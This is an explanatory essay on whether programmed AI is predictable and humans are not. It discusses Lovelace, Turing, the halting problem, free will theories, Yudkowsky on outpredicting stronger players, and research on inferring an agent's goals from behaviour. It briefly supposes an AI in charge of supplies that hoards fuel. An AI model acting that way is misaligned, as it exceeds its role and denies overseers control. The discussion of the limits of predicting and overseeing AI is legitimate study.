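# The argument that AI behaviour is fixed by its programming while humans act irrationally and unpredictably

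## The argument and the words it depends on

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long contrasted the behaviour of machines with that of people. On this view, a computer only carries out its program, so its behaviour is fixed and anyone who knows the program can predict it, while people act against their own interests, change their minds for no reason and surprise even those who know them well. The usual reply is that natural selection shaped human behaviour much as programmers and training shape a machine's, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The dispute draws on computer science, game theory, evolutionary biology and psychology.

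The argument seldom appears complete in one place. Put together from its usual parts, it runs:

1. A program fixes what an AI system does.
2. The system therefore takes whichever option its program scores highest.
3. Its behaviour is therefore predictable.
4. People often choose irrationally, and they surprise us.
5. Machines and people therefore differ in kind.

Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine* gives the fullest defence of the claim that computers do only what they are programmed to do. Halpern, a programmer who joined IBM in 1957, starts from Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that a computing engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform, which Alan Turing disputed in 1950. He calls the computer a "perfectly obedient servant". Mind Matters, a site on natural and artificial intelligence, made the same claim more briefly in 2022. Founding Fuel's *‘As machines become more intelligent,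 they also become unpredictable’* addresses the human half of the argument, treating mysterious and creative action as routine in people and unexpected in machines. The argument about programs was still being made in a discussion of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that computers always follow the software their developers gave them "and nothing else".

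### An exchange about pets

A thread on the forum LessWrong shows what happens when someone challenges the argument. On 12 January 2011, a blogger whom the commenters call Fish published *why training a.i. isn't like training your pets* on World of Weird Things. He was responding to a paper from the Singularity Institute, a group that worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and he thought it was absurd to propose programming an AI to find cooperation rewarding. He wrote that rewards work on an animal because evolution gave it a brain that makes some actions feel good, whereas a computer has no such circuit and "will do only what it knows how to do".

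XiXi shared the post on LessWrong in *Link*, and Fish defended it there. One commenter objected that neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that breed and select candidate solutions) often don't do what people tell them. Fish replied that they do "precisely what they're told", and that when a computer does something weird the cause is a bug. Another commenter accepted this but said it doesn't help, because a programmer whose own mistake wipes her disk still loses her files, even though the machine followed her instructions. The commenter added that people also follow instructions in that sense, since DNA carries programs that build brains, yet nobody thinks this makes humans harmless. Fish rejected the comparison. He said that source code is a complete blueprint of a program's reactions, whereas DNA only regulates which proteins a cell makes, and brains organise themselves with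 the help of cues from their surroundings.

He has a point about DNA, which specifies much less than the code of a web service does. But "told" has two meanings in his replies. It can mean that the machine executes its instructions, which any working computer does, or that it does what the person who wrote them intended. His own example in XiXi's thread shows the difference. To demonstrate how easily one can forbid a machine to do something, he wrote a few lines of Java meant to stop it from adding two even numbers. But his condition allows the addition only if both numbers are odd. The program executes its instructions correctly and refuses 2 + 4, as he wanted, but it also refuses 2 + 3, which he presumably did not want.

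Halpern, the most thorough defender of the claim about programs, concedes that programmed behaviour is not always predictable. He writes that robots will do what we told them to do, which need not be what we want, and that if a designer puts enough layers of processing between detection and action, it may become impossible to foresee how the system will handle a particular case. This does little damage to his position, because his concern is whether the machine decides anything, and he is sure that it doesn't.

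Those who accept the argument draw two different conclusions from it. One is that AI is safe, or at least easy to correct. Fish imagined an AI in charge of supplies that starts hoarding fuel. He thought the cause would be a bug or a bad sensor, and that someone could fix the sensor or override the command. He accepted in the thread that any AI can get out of control, but disagreed about how to manage it. Halpern likewise calls fears of robots taking over baseless. The other conclusion is that humans keep an advantage. HackerNoon's *Humans Are the Improbability Drive AI Can’t Copy* says that a machine will never break the pattern for no reason, and calls this "the human edge". William Dembski, in his endorsement of Marks's *Non-Computable You* (2022), credits the book with showing that people have capacities machines will never match.

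Predictability is the machine's great virtue in the first moral and a handicap in the second. Both assume that a programmed machine is predictable. The first, reassuring one also assumes that whoever can foresee a machine's behaviour can stop it. A reply at Astral Codex Ten casts doubt on that last assumption with the example of the chess program Stockfish, which is "only" following its programming but can still beat Magnus Carlsen. Knowing that Stockfish will play the strongest move it can find does not help its opponent.

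### Deterministic, predictable, maximising, rational

Much of the argument's weakness comes from treating four properties as one, including determinism and predictability. A system is *deterministic* if the same internal state and the same input always give the same output. It is *predictable* if a stated observer, with stated information and computing time, can forecast its behaviour better than chance. Unlike determinism, predictability therefore depends on the observer as well as the system. Delacroix (2021) calls a surprise trivial when it stems only from our limited ability to store and process data. An observer with a better memory and a faster computer would not have been surprised.

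A *maximiser* always takes the option with the highest score. The score is the number a system uses to rank an option, and it may differ from what the option is worth to anyone. Behaviour is *rational* if it best serves a stated goal given the chooser's information, and *irrational* otherwise. Neither "rational" nor "irrational" has a definite meaning until someone names the goal.

When results are uncertain, a common score is the expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that has a one in four chance of paying £100, and pays nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.25 × £100 + 0.75 × £0 = £25. A maximiser using this score chooses the ticket over a certain £20. Suppose its information supports a probability of one in four, but a fault in its program makes it use one in ten. The ticket then scores £10, so the system takes the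 £20. It is still a maximiser, but its choice is irrational relative to the goal of making money.

The properties come apart in ordinary cases:

| Has this property | Lacks this one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Rational | A chess program, meant to win, that always plays the legal move that comes first in the alphabet |
| Deterministic | Predictable | A generator of pseudorandom numbers, for an observer who does not know its starting number |
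| Predictable | Deterministic | A weighted coin that lands heads nine times in ten |
| Maximising | Deterministic | A game program that picks at random among moves with equal top scores |
| Maximising | Rational | A chess program, meant to win, that scores a move only by the piece it captures and so gives up its queen for a pawn |
| Rational | Maximising | A commuter who takes the fastest route by habit and never scores the alternatives |

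Some such programs exist. In *30 Weird Chess Algorithms*, Erdi describes a hobbyist who wrote thirty chess programs and made them compete, and remarks on how badly they play. Stratigery's *Algorithmic Squava player Elo ratings* describes two programs for the board game squava that choose at random among moves with the same score. They always pick a top-scoring move but may play differently when the same position comes up again, and their programmer finds them more fun to play against because of this.

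Random choice means picking among options by a chance process with set probabilities. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. Computers mostly do it with pseudorandom numbers, which come from a deterministic rule but are hard to tell from chance without the rule's starting number, the seed. For example, a simple rule might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From the seed 7, this rule always gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12. Anyone could soon work out a rule this small from its output, but generators built for serious use are much harder to work out.

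A program that uses pseudorandom numbers is still deterministic if the seed counts as part of its internal state, though an observer without the seed can't tell what it will do next. If the program takes its numbers from physical noise instead, it isn't deterministic. Mind Matters allows for random elements in algorithms and gives the example of Monopoly, where the rules are fixed but the game depends on the dice. Someone who accepts this can still say that a program fixes the rules, but not that it fixes every move.

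The human half of the argument has the same fault, because "irrational" does not mean "surprising". A man who wants to save money but spends part of every pay packet on lottery tickets is irrational relative to that goal, yet his newsagent can predict which day he will buy them. Those who argue this way also describe machines by their mechanism but people by how their behaviour looks to an observer. To show a difference in kind, they would have to apply the same test to both.

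### Rules, search and training

The claim that a system takes its best-scoring option is true of only some programs. Fish's Java rule contains no scores and no options to rank. The computer applies the condition he wrote, and a careful reader can tell from the code what will happen, though Fish himself did not foresee it.

A classic chess program works by search. Its programmers supply the legal moves, a way of scoring positions, and a procedure that looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies and carries the scores back to the position on the board. This is the maximiser the argument refers to, but nobody wrote down the move it will make. According to *Playing Strength*, a reference page on chess programming, the time needed grows exponentially with depth. It is roughly proportional to the number of branches at each turn raised to the power of the depth, so 30 branches and a depth of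 six give 30⁶, or 729 million positions. A person who has read every line of the program still has to get through that search somehow to learn the move.

A neural network's behaviour comes from training. Programmers give the network inputs paired with correct outputs, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, the weights, until its outputs are close to the correct ones. Other methods use feedback on the system's own actions, which a writer in Scientific American likens to teaching a dog to sit, the comparison that Fish's title rejects. In both cases programmers write the training procedure, and training sets the weights that produce the behaviour. *Grown, Not Crafted*, a page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes modern AIs as code that is grown, "unlike traditional handcrafted software".

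Halpern knows this but does not change his view. He says that a network that recognises cats might, for all we know, rely on a single pixel in the upper right corner that happened to be lit in every sample picture. He expects investigators to find out how such networks work inside, and everyone then to see that they are just more software. He may be right, but nobody doubted that they are software, and a later explanation would not have helped anyone predict what the network had already done.

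Training improves a network's score on some measure, such as the rate of correct answers, but the finished network need not compute that score when it acts, let alone choose whatever maximises it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program around it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the choices are spread. The program always takes the most probable word only at the lowest temperature, and even that word may not be the most useful one.

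In the dispute over DNA, Fish treats source code as a complete blueprint, which fits hand-written programs. But the source code of a trained network mostly describes how to learn, and what the network does depends heavily on the examples it was trained on. This is close to what Fish said about genes and brains.

### How predictable people take AI to be

Many people imagine AI as something closer to a hand-written program. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, discusses a survey in which only 28% of respondents knew that a chatbot guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned. About two thirds believed that it gives stored answers, either by looking up the exact answer in a database (45%) or by following a script of prewritten responses (21%). The other 6% believed that a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct.

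In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) compared how predictable a system feels to people with how well they predict it. They first asked 20 crowdworkers what understanding an AI system means to them, and most brought up predictability without prompting. They then asked another 20 what it is like to feel able to predict one. One answered that the system follows rules, "so given a certain input it should always produce the same output". Others liked a little unpredictability. One participant thought current AI was fairly predictable because it has no conscious thought, and expected it to become slightly unpredictable once it does. The argument makes the same contrast between machines and minds.

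The researchers used these answers, ratings from six experts, written interviews with 25 more crowdworkers and a trial on 200 people to develop a questionnaire of six statements that users rate from 1 to 7. They then gave it to another 200 people, who had used a simple program for classifying restaurant reviews. The program adds up a positive or negative value for each word and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. It is deterministic, but it classes "Wasn't good..." as positive because it handles negations and contractions badly. For 50 participants, the researchers added random noise to the word values, a medium amount for 25 and a large amount for the other 25. Everyone saw 20 examples, predicted how the program would classify new sentences, and then filled in the questionnaire.

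Noise made people's predictions significantly worse but had no detectable effect on how predictable they felt the program to be. Across the whole sample, the average predictability rating was 5.39 out of 7. The simple correlation between these ratings and correct prediction was only 0.05, though a more flexible statistical model found that people who gave higher ratings predicted somewhat better. People who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately.

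Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a sentence sounds positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program. The earlier trial fits that guess. Its fictional system sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, a task on which nobody has prior opinions, and the ratings did differ with how predictable the researchers had made the system. So feeling that a machine is predictable seems to be weak evidence that one can predict it, at least where the user already has views about the right answer. Each noisy group had only 25 members, however, so the researchers could have missed a modest fall in the ratings. The review program is also far simpler than a language model, and the researchers do not claim that effects of the same size would appear in more complex systems.

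## Whether a system that follows a program can surprise us or choose

### Lovelace's warning

The claim that a computer does only what its program tells it to do goes back to the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage began planning in the 1830s but never finished. It would have taken its instructions from punched cards. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, wrote an account of the design, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation with notes of her own.

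In *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, Menabrea calls the engine "simply an automaton which acts according to the laws imposed upon it", and Lovelace writes that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She says it carries out the operations that people give it, so it can work through a mathematical analysis but can't anticipate a mathematical truth. She offers this as a warning against exaggeration, because she thinks people tend to overrate something remarkable at first and then undervalue it once they find they have gone too far.

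Part of Lovelace's case for building the engine is that its users would not know its results in advance. The engine could solve a formula that nobody had worked out, as long as they knew which operations to perform. One of her examples is the Moon's motion. Astronomers had published rival values for about 295 of the numbers that describe it, of which only 101 agreed exactly and 14 differed even in sign. She thought the engine would eliminate the errors of calculation. She also imagined people inventing arbitrary mathematical laws and setting the engine to work on them, which would give results "we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little practical use from this. Those who cite her for the view that programmed machines are predictable are therefore crediting her with a claim she did not make.

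### Turing's reply

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agrees that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but adds that Babbage's Analytical Engine may still have been capable of it. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, the engine could have imitated any machine that moves between definite states. If any such machine can originate something, the engine could have done so too.

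Turing then considers two variants of Lovelace's claim. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asks who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or from following well-known general principles. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replies that machines surprise him "with great frequency". He calculates in a hurry, assumes that the voltage in one place is the same as in another, forgets the assumption, and gets a result he did not expect.

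Turing expected his critic to reply that the surprise came from a creative mental act of Turing's own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative mental act when the surprise comes from a person or a book. If the observer's contribution counts against the machine, it counts against other people too. He also thought the critic's reply changed the subject from surprise to consciousness.

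Turing traces the view that machines can't surprise us to the assumption that whoever learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. This assumption is often useful, but it is false. Someone who knows the rules of chess and the position on the board has all the information needed to work out whether White can force a win, but usually doesn't know the answer. The third step of the argument relies on the same assumption when it concludes that, because a program fixes a system's behaviour, someone who has the program can foresee that behaviour.

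The voltage example is weak, though, because a more careful engineer would not have been surprised. Delacroix calls this a trivial surprise, and she gives a better example in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021). AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played a legal move whose value none of the experts had anticipated, and they had to reconsider their understanding of the game. Delacroix also objects that Turing replaced Lovelace's question about whether machines can originate anything with one about whether they can surprise us. To originate something, in Delacroix's view, a system must interpret the expectations that people share, and challenge them while remaining intelligible. She thought in 2021 that learning machines arguably couldn't do this. She may have been right, but this doesn't show that machines are predictable, because a machine that originates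 nothing can still do something nobody foresaw.

A machine that learns is more likely to surprise us. Turing expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A teacher who knows few of a machine's rules may predict its output better than a programmer who knows them all. Turing also considers how a machine can learn if its rules completely describe how it will react. He accepts that those rules never change, but says that learning changes other, more limited rules that hold only for a time. He suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

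### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing agrees that people do not seem to live by a rule book, and he thinks it impossible to write rules that cover every eventuality. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but that rule does not cover a fault that lights both. He may decide that it is safest to stop, but that decision may lead to another difficulty later.

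Some conclude from this that people can't be machines. As Turing reconstructs their reasoning, a man who regulated his life by a definite set of rules of conduct would be no better than a machine, but there are no such rules, so men are not machines. This is invalid because something may be a machine without having rules of conduct, just as a man who has not been swimming may be wet from the rain.

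Turing suspects that people overlook the mistake because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction, such as "Stop if you see red lights", that a person can be conscious of and act on. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", and the person reacts without consulting any rule.

If we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, the reasoning becomes valid. Every machine obeys laws of behaviour, so a person not governed by such laws could not be a machine. But the premise that no such laws govern people is then in doubt. We can easily convince ourselves that we have no complete set of rules of conduct, but we can find laws of behaviour only by scientific observation, and we could never say that we had searched enough to be sure there are none. Turing adds that he had written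 a small program and believed nobody could learn to predict its future replies from its past ones.

This doesn't prove that complete laws of human behaviour exist, but it does mean that erratic conduct is poor evidence against them. A trained neural network can also obey laws of behaviour without having rules of conduct. Its weights and input determine the probabilities of its possible outputs, though nobody has given it a rule for each case.

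Turing accepts one real difference between brains and digital computers. A computer moves between definite states, so anyone who knows its present state reasonably accurately, and can do the calculation, can predict its later state reasonably accurately. In the nervous system, a small error about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the size of the next. He replies that a digital computer could still imitate a continuous machine by giving the right sort of answer, without predicting the machine's exact answer. If asked for the value of π, it might choose at random among the values from 3.12 to 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55. A brain may well be harder to predict than a computer whose state we know, but this doesn't mean that its behaviour follows no laws.

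### Choosing without chance

Someone can accept all this and still deny, as Halpern does, that a machine ever chooses. Whether he is right depends on what choosing requires. The philosopher List (2025) proposes three conditions for free will in *Can AI systems have free will?*. A system has *intentional agency* if it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It has *alternative possibilities* if it could take different courses of action. It has *causal control* if its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, List would not have raised his arm in a committee vote without the intention to vote yes, and with that intention he would also have raised it in other similar circumstances.

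List applies the same test to people and machines, asking whether we have good reasons to explain what they do in these terms. He says the success of such an explanation is evidence of free will, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

Alternative possibilities look hardest for a programmed system to have, since its state and input may fix what it does next. List argues that it can still have them, because possibility depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose a system has four detailed states, and state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 to state 4. A less detailed description counts states 1 and 2 as considering an offer, state 3 as accepting it and state 4 as refusing it. The system is deterministic in the detailed description, but it has two possibilities in the less detailed one, because a system that is considering an offer may go on to accept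 or refuse it. List thinks choice belongs to the less detailed level, in people as well as machines, and that determinism at the detailed level is irrelevant.

List doesn't think that free will requires unpredictability. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so friends who know this can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it. People are often predictable because they act for reasons that others understand. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks that Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values. If List is right, a machine's predictability does not show that it makes no choices.

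List does not credit every program with free will. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move it scores highest, but we can also describe it as a rule that assigns a next position to each position on the board. He thinks the second description works equally well, so he sees no need to call the computer free. It seems doubtful that the second description works as well, because for most positions nobody can say what the rule assigns without running the search. List concedes in a footnote that a description that still needs the scores may not have eliminated choice. He would allow free will for a system so complex that explaining it without goals and beliefs becomes infeasible.

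In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) uses the same conditions to argue for a bolder conclusion, that agents which combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act already have what he calls functional free will. According to the news site The Debrief, he examined two agents, one of them in the video game Minecraft, and found that both seem to meet all three conditions. He said that anyone who wants to understand the latest agents and predict what they will do has to assume that they have free will. If Martela is right, being predictable doesn't show that a machine can't choose, because we predict what it will do by assuming that it can.

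List claims less than Martela about current systems. He also rejects Martela's distinction between functional and physical free will, because it may make the functional kind look inferior. A language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, as if it had no stable beliefs, and List discusses this as a difficulty for both their views. He replies that an accurate internal picture of the world could help a model predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

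### Chance and control

Incompatibilists, who think that nobody can have free will if determinism is true, would not accept List's account of possibility. In the example above, a system in state 1 was always going to accept the offer, and describing it only as "considering" leaves out the detail that determined this. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, incompatibilists typically think free will requires that a person could have acted otherwise given exactly the same physical facts. Some instead require that the person be the source of the action, in a sense that determinism would rule out.

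Incompatibilists argue that determinism rules out free will, whether or not anyone can predict what a person will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives a principle they often use. If it is not up to a woman whether an event occurs, and not up to her whether, if it occurs, she performs a certain action, then it is not up to her whether she performs that action. If determinism is true, the state of the world before her birth and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. Neither was up to her, so none of her actions is. The same reasoning applies to a deterministic program, because its code, starting state and input were not up to it.

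This argument is hard to resist if "up to her" means that she could have acted otherwise even if everything before the action had been the same. Compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can both exist, can say that an action is up to her if it depends in the right way on her own reasons. In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. Even if incompatibilists are right that people are free only if determinism is false, that does not yet separate people from machines. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "far from obvious how indeterminism would help".

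The luck objection explains why. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and is torn between keeping it and handing it in. A chance event in her brain, equally likely to go either way, settles the decision, and she hands it in. If we could replay the world many times from just before that event, she would keep the wallet in about half the replays, with the same character, reasons and deliberation every time. The outcomes would differ only because of the chance event, which she does not control.

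Suppose a robot finds the wallet. Its program gives both options the same score and picks one with a random number generator that uses physical noise. The robot would also keep the wallet in about half the replays, and it has no more control over the noise than the woman has over the event in her brain. Anyone who thinks chance makes her free needs to explain why it doesn't make the robot free too. If the generator were pseudorandom, every replay would come out the same, because rewinding would restore the seed. But Turing points out that observers can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, since a program that uses the digits of π can produce a similar effect. He adds that a machine with a random element is sometimes said to have free will, though he would not use the phrase himself.

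In this debate, libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will. Some reply that the woman's reasons explain her choice whichever way it goes, because her honesty made one decision more likely and her wish for money made the other more likely. But a robot's scores can also raise the probabilities of its options, so this reply does not favour the woman over the robot.

Robert Kane answers the luck objection by appealing to effort. He thinks free will depends on certain undetermined choices, which he calls self-forming actions, such as those a person makes when torn between duty and self-interest. He compares them to a man hitting a glass tabletop to shatter it. Whether the glass breaks may be a matter of chance, but if it does, the man has done what he was trying to do and may well be responsible. Kane says a torn person makes two efforts at once, one towards each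 choice, so whichever choice she makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. He also denies that anyone could replay exactly the same effort, because its strength is indeterminate, like the position or momentum of a particle. Critics answer that the luck objection doesn't need an exact replay, as long as nothing before the choice accounts for which way it goes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions the two efforts, because it seems irrational to try to make two choices that obviously exclude each other. A more serious problem is that the man is responsible for the broken glass because he struck it freely, so the woman's efforts would have to be free as well. Kane can trace their freedom to her earlier choices, but he can't do this for her first ones. The philosopher Alfred Mele reduces the problem by pointing out that a young child makes these first choices and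 needs only a little responsibility for them. A boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves some credit, even if there was a chance that he would take it, and his responsibility can grow as his choices shape his character.

Even if Kane is right, chance alone does not separate the woman from the robot. An engineer could give a robot two processes that work towards opposite choices and let physical noise determine which one finishes. These processes would fail to count as two efforts only if the robot isn't trying to do anything, and whether it is trying is a question about intentional agency.

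Mele has also described a kind of freedom in which chance comes in earlier, by affecting which considerations come to mind. The person's judgement of them can then settle the decision. A program that draws a random sample of options and takes the highest-scoring one works similarly. Chance takes away little control in either case, since the choice still follows from the chooser's own evaluation. But most incompatibilists would object that events that were not up to the chooser still settle the decision.

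Agent-causal theories distinguish people from machines more sharply. According to these theories, a person is a lasting thing, not a series of events in a brain, and she directly causes her free decisions without anything determining her to do so. If people had this power and machines lacked it, they would differ in kind. Critics reply that luck remains a problem, because the same person with the same history could have caused either decision. Derk Pereboom argues that free will requires this power, but he thinks the evidence is against its existence.

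## Proofs that fixed rules need not make behaviour predictable

The third step of the argument is that if a program fixes what a system does, the system is predictable. This inference fails even for some very short programs, for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, seeing the program helps an observer who doesn't know the rule, but not one who already knows it and needs a more accurate measurement of the starting point.

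### A hidden rule

Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its response to an untried number. He thought that observing the machine for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years", would not reveal even this program's rule.

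Trying every input would have taken more than 600 million years, at two seconds for each of the 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers, counting those that begin with zeros. But Turing offered a challenge rather than a proof, and a good codebreaker might have met it. Anyone with a listing of the program could also have worked out each reply by following the instructions, so the program was unpredictable only to people who had nothing but its replies to go on.

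### Small errors that grow

An observer who knows the rule exactly can still make wrong predictions if she knows the starting point only roughly. Take the rule x → 4x(1 − x), applied again to each result. From 0.3 it gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, then 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376, and so on. Suppose the true starting point is 0.3 but the observer measures it as 0.3001.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.3001 |
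|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 |
| 13 | 0.9883 | 0.5002 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 |

Her forecast is good for eight steps but useless by the fourteenth. For almost every starting point, the error doubles on average at each step until it is about as large as the numbers themselves. To forecast ten more steps, she would have to measure the starting point about a thousand times more accurately, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

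Turing knew that errors can grow like this in nature. He says that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A digital computer's definite states protect it from small physical disturbances, since a slight change in voltage does not turn a 0 into a 1. But the error still grows if a computer applies the rule above to 0.3001 instead of 0.3. A forecaster can, however, copy every digit of a computer's state exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. This advantage shrinks when the program takes its input from a camera or a thermometer, because the forecaster then has to predict the readings too.

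### No method for every program

No method can predict what every program will do more quickly than running it, even when the rule and the exact starting state are known. The best-known proof concerns the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Strachey (1965), in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, gave a short proof that no program can examine any program and always report correctly whether it stops. Turing had given him a proof in 1953, but he had forgotten the details. Suppose such a program, T, exists. Strachey then writes a program, P, that begins by applying T to P itself. If T reports that P stops, P loops for ever. If T reports that P never stops, P stops at once. T is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, later had a computer check a version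 of the proof, although they suggested some of the definitions and intermediate steps themselves.

Strachey claims that no checker can tell "in every case" whether a program will stop. A checker that sometimes reports "don't know" could still be right whenever it gives a definite answer. It could easily determine that a program which prints one word and ends will stop, and that a program whose only instruction is to go back to the beginning will not. For any checker, a programmer can write a program on which it fails, but another checker, or a person, may still be able to predict what that program does, so the proof doesn't identify a program that nobody can predict.

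The theorem also assumes unlimited storage, which no real computer has. If a deterministic machine receives no new input and returns to a state it has been in before, it must repeat itself for ever. A machine with N possible states therefore either stops or starts repeating within N steps, and an observer could in principle wait to find out which. One of Turing's examples is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one each second, so it repeats after three seconds. But he puts the number of states of the Manchester computer at about 10^50,000, so waiting for a real computer to stop or repeat could take far too long to be practical.

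### A forecast that changes the behaviour

Strachey's P does the opposite of whatever T reports about it. A much simpler machine can do the opposite of what any forecaster predicts. It has a red light, a green light and a slot for a forecast of which light will come on. It always lights the colour that was not forecast, so any forecast put into the slot will be wrong.

Yet an observer who keeps her forecast to herself can easily predict the machine. When she sees someone put in "red", she knows that the green light will come on. A forecast put in the slot becomes part of the machine's input, and the machine is built so that its output never matches its input.

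Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Some think it shows that a deterministic universe would be unpredictable even to someone who knew its laws and initial state perfectly, and argue from this that determinism leaves room for free will. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) rejects the argument and holds that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. The case of the silent observer supports this, at least for the machine with two lights, although nobody can give that machine a correct forecast. The same may be true of a contrary child, who asks for vanilla when someone says she will choose chocolate. But the machine is more reliably contrary than any child, so defying forecasts does not set people apart from programmed systems.

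### Unpredictable moves and predictable outcomes

A program can also be hard to predict because it is more skilled than the person predicting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted for it. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of its moves.

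The word "all" matters here, because a beginner can predict the next move when only one is legal. The game must also allow more skill than the observer has. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies, and will rarely surprise her. Yudkowsky adds that a system can surprise people without being more capable than they are, if it searches options they find hard to consider.

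An observer who can't predict a stronger player's moves can still predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell them apart by their moves, and in any given position he would guess the same move for both. But he expects Kasparov to win because he believes Kasparov is the better player. He also imagines visiting a strange city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where they started, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

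In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky describes this as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". To distinguish this unpredictability from randomness, he imagines a program that picks its chess moves at random, with the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. He would be as unsure of the program's next move as of Kasparov's, but the program would play worse because it would sometimes make a dreadful move that Kasparov would never make.

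Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* were unimpressed. One pointed out that we can't calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers either, but we know it will end up in the hole, and asked whether that makes gravity intelligent. Another replied that the probability of each bounce is enough to predict where the ball will finish, whereas to predict the result of Kasparov's game we also need to know that he is trying to win. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat. Nobody can say when it will turn on the heating, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the room will stay at 20°C.

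The thermostat is the best of these comparisons because it explains how the outcome can be more predictable than the steps. Each step depends on what is needed at the time to reach the goal, so if someone closes a road, the friend takes another. A thousand tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly give between 450 and 550 heads, but the tosses don't adjust to reach a goal, so if someone bends the coin, nothing will bring the proportion back to half.

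### What past behaviour leaves open

To forecast an outcome in this way, an observer has to know the system's goals and its beliefs about the world. Often she can only infer these from its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out the limits of such inferences.

Their assumptions favour the observer. The AI has an internal model of causes and effects and always takes the option with the highest expected value according to that model, so it is the maximiser described in the argument's second step. The observer can measure the quantity it maximises. In the familiar setting, the AI's model also gives the correct probabilities for the results of each decision, a condition the researchers call grounding. The observer has seen all those results too, but she can't look inside the AI.

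Bellot and colleagues call the AI *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can prove that there is at least one option it will not take. The proof must hold for every internal model that fits what she has seen. The AI is *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one option in this way. When there are only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and in two of them blood pressure is at a certain level. Treatment A works for two kinds of patient in five and B for three in five, so the AI prescribes B. Its owners then consider using it for people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The observer knows how the treatments work for the two kinds of patient who were at that level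 already: A helps one of them and B helps both. She has never seen what happens to the other three kinds when a drug changes their blood pressure. Two internal models may agree about everything she has seen and disagree about this:

| Setting and internal model | A works for | B works for | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting, either model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | B |
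| With the second drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | A |

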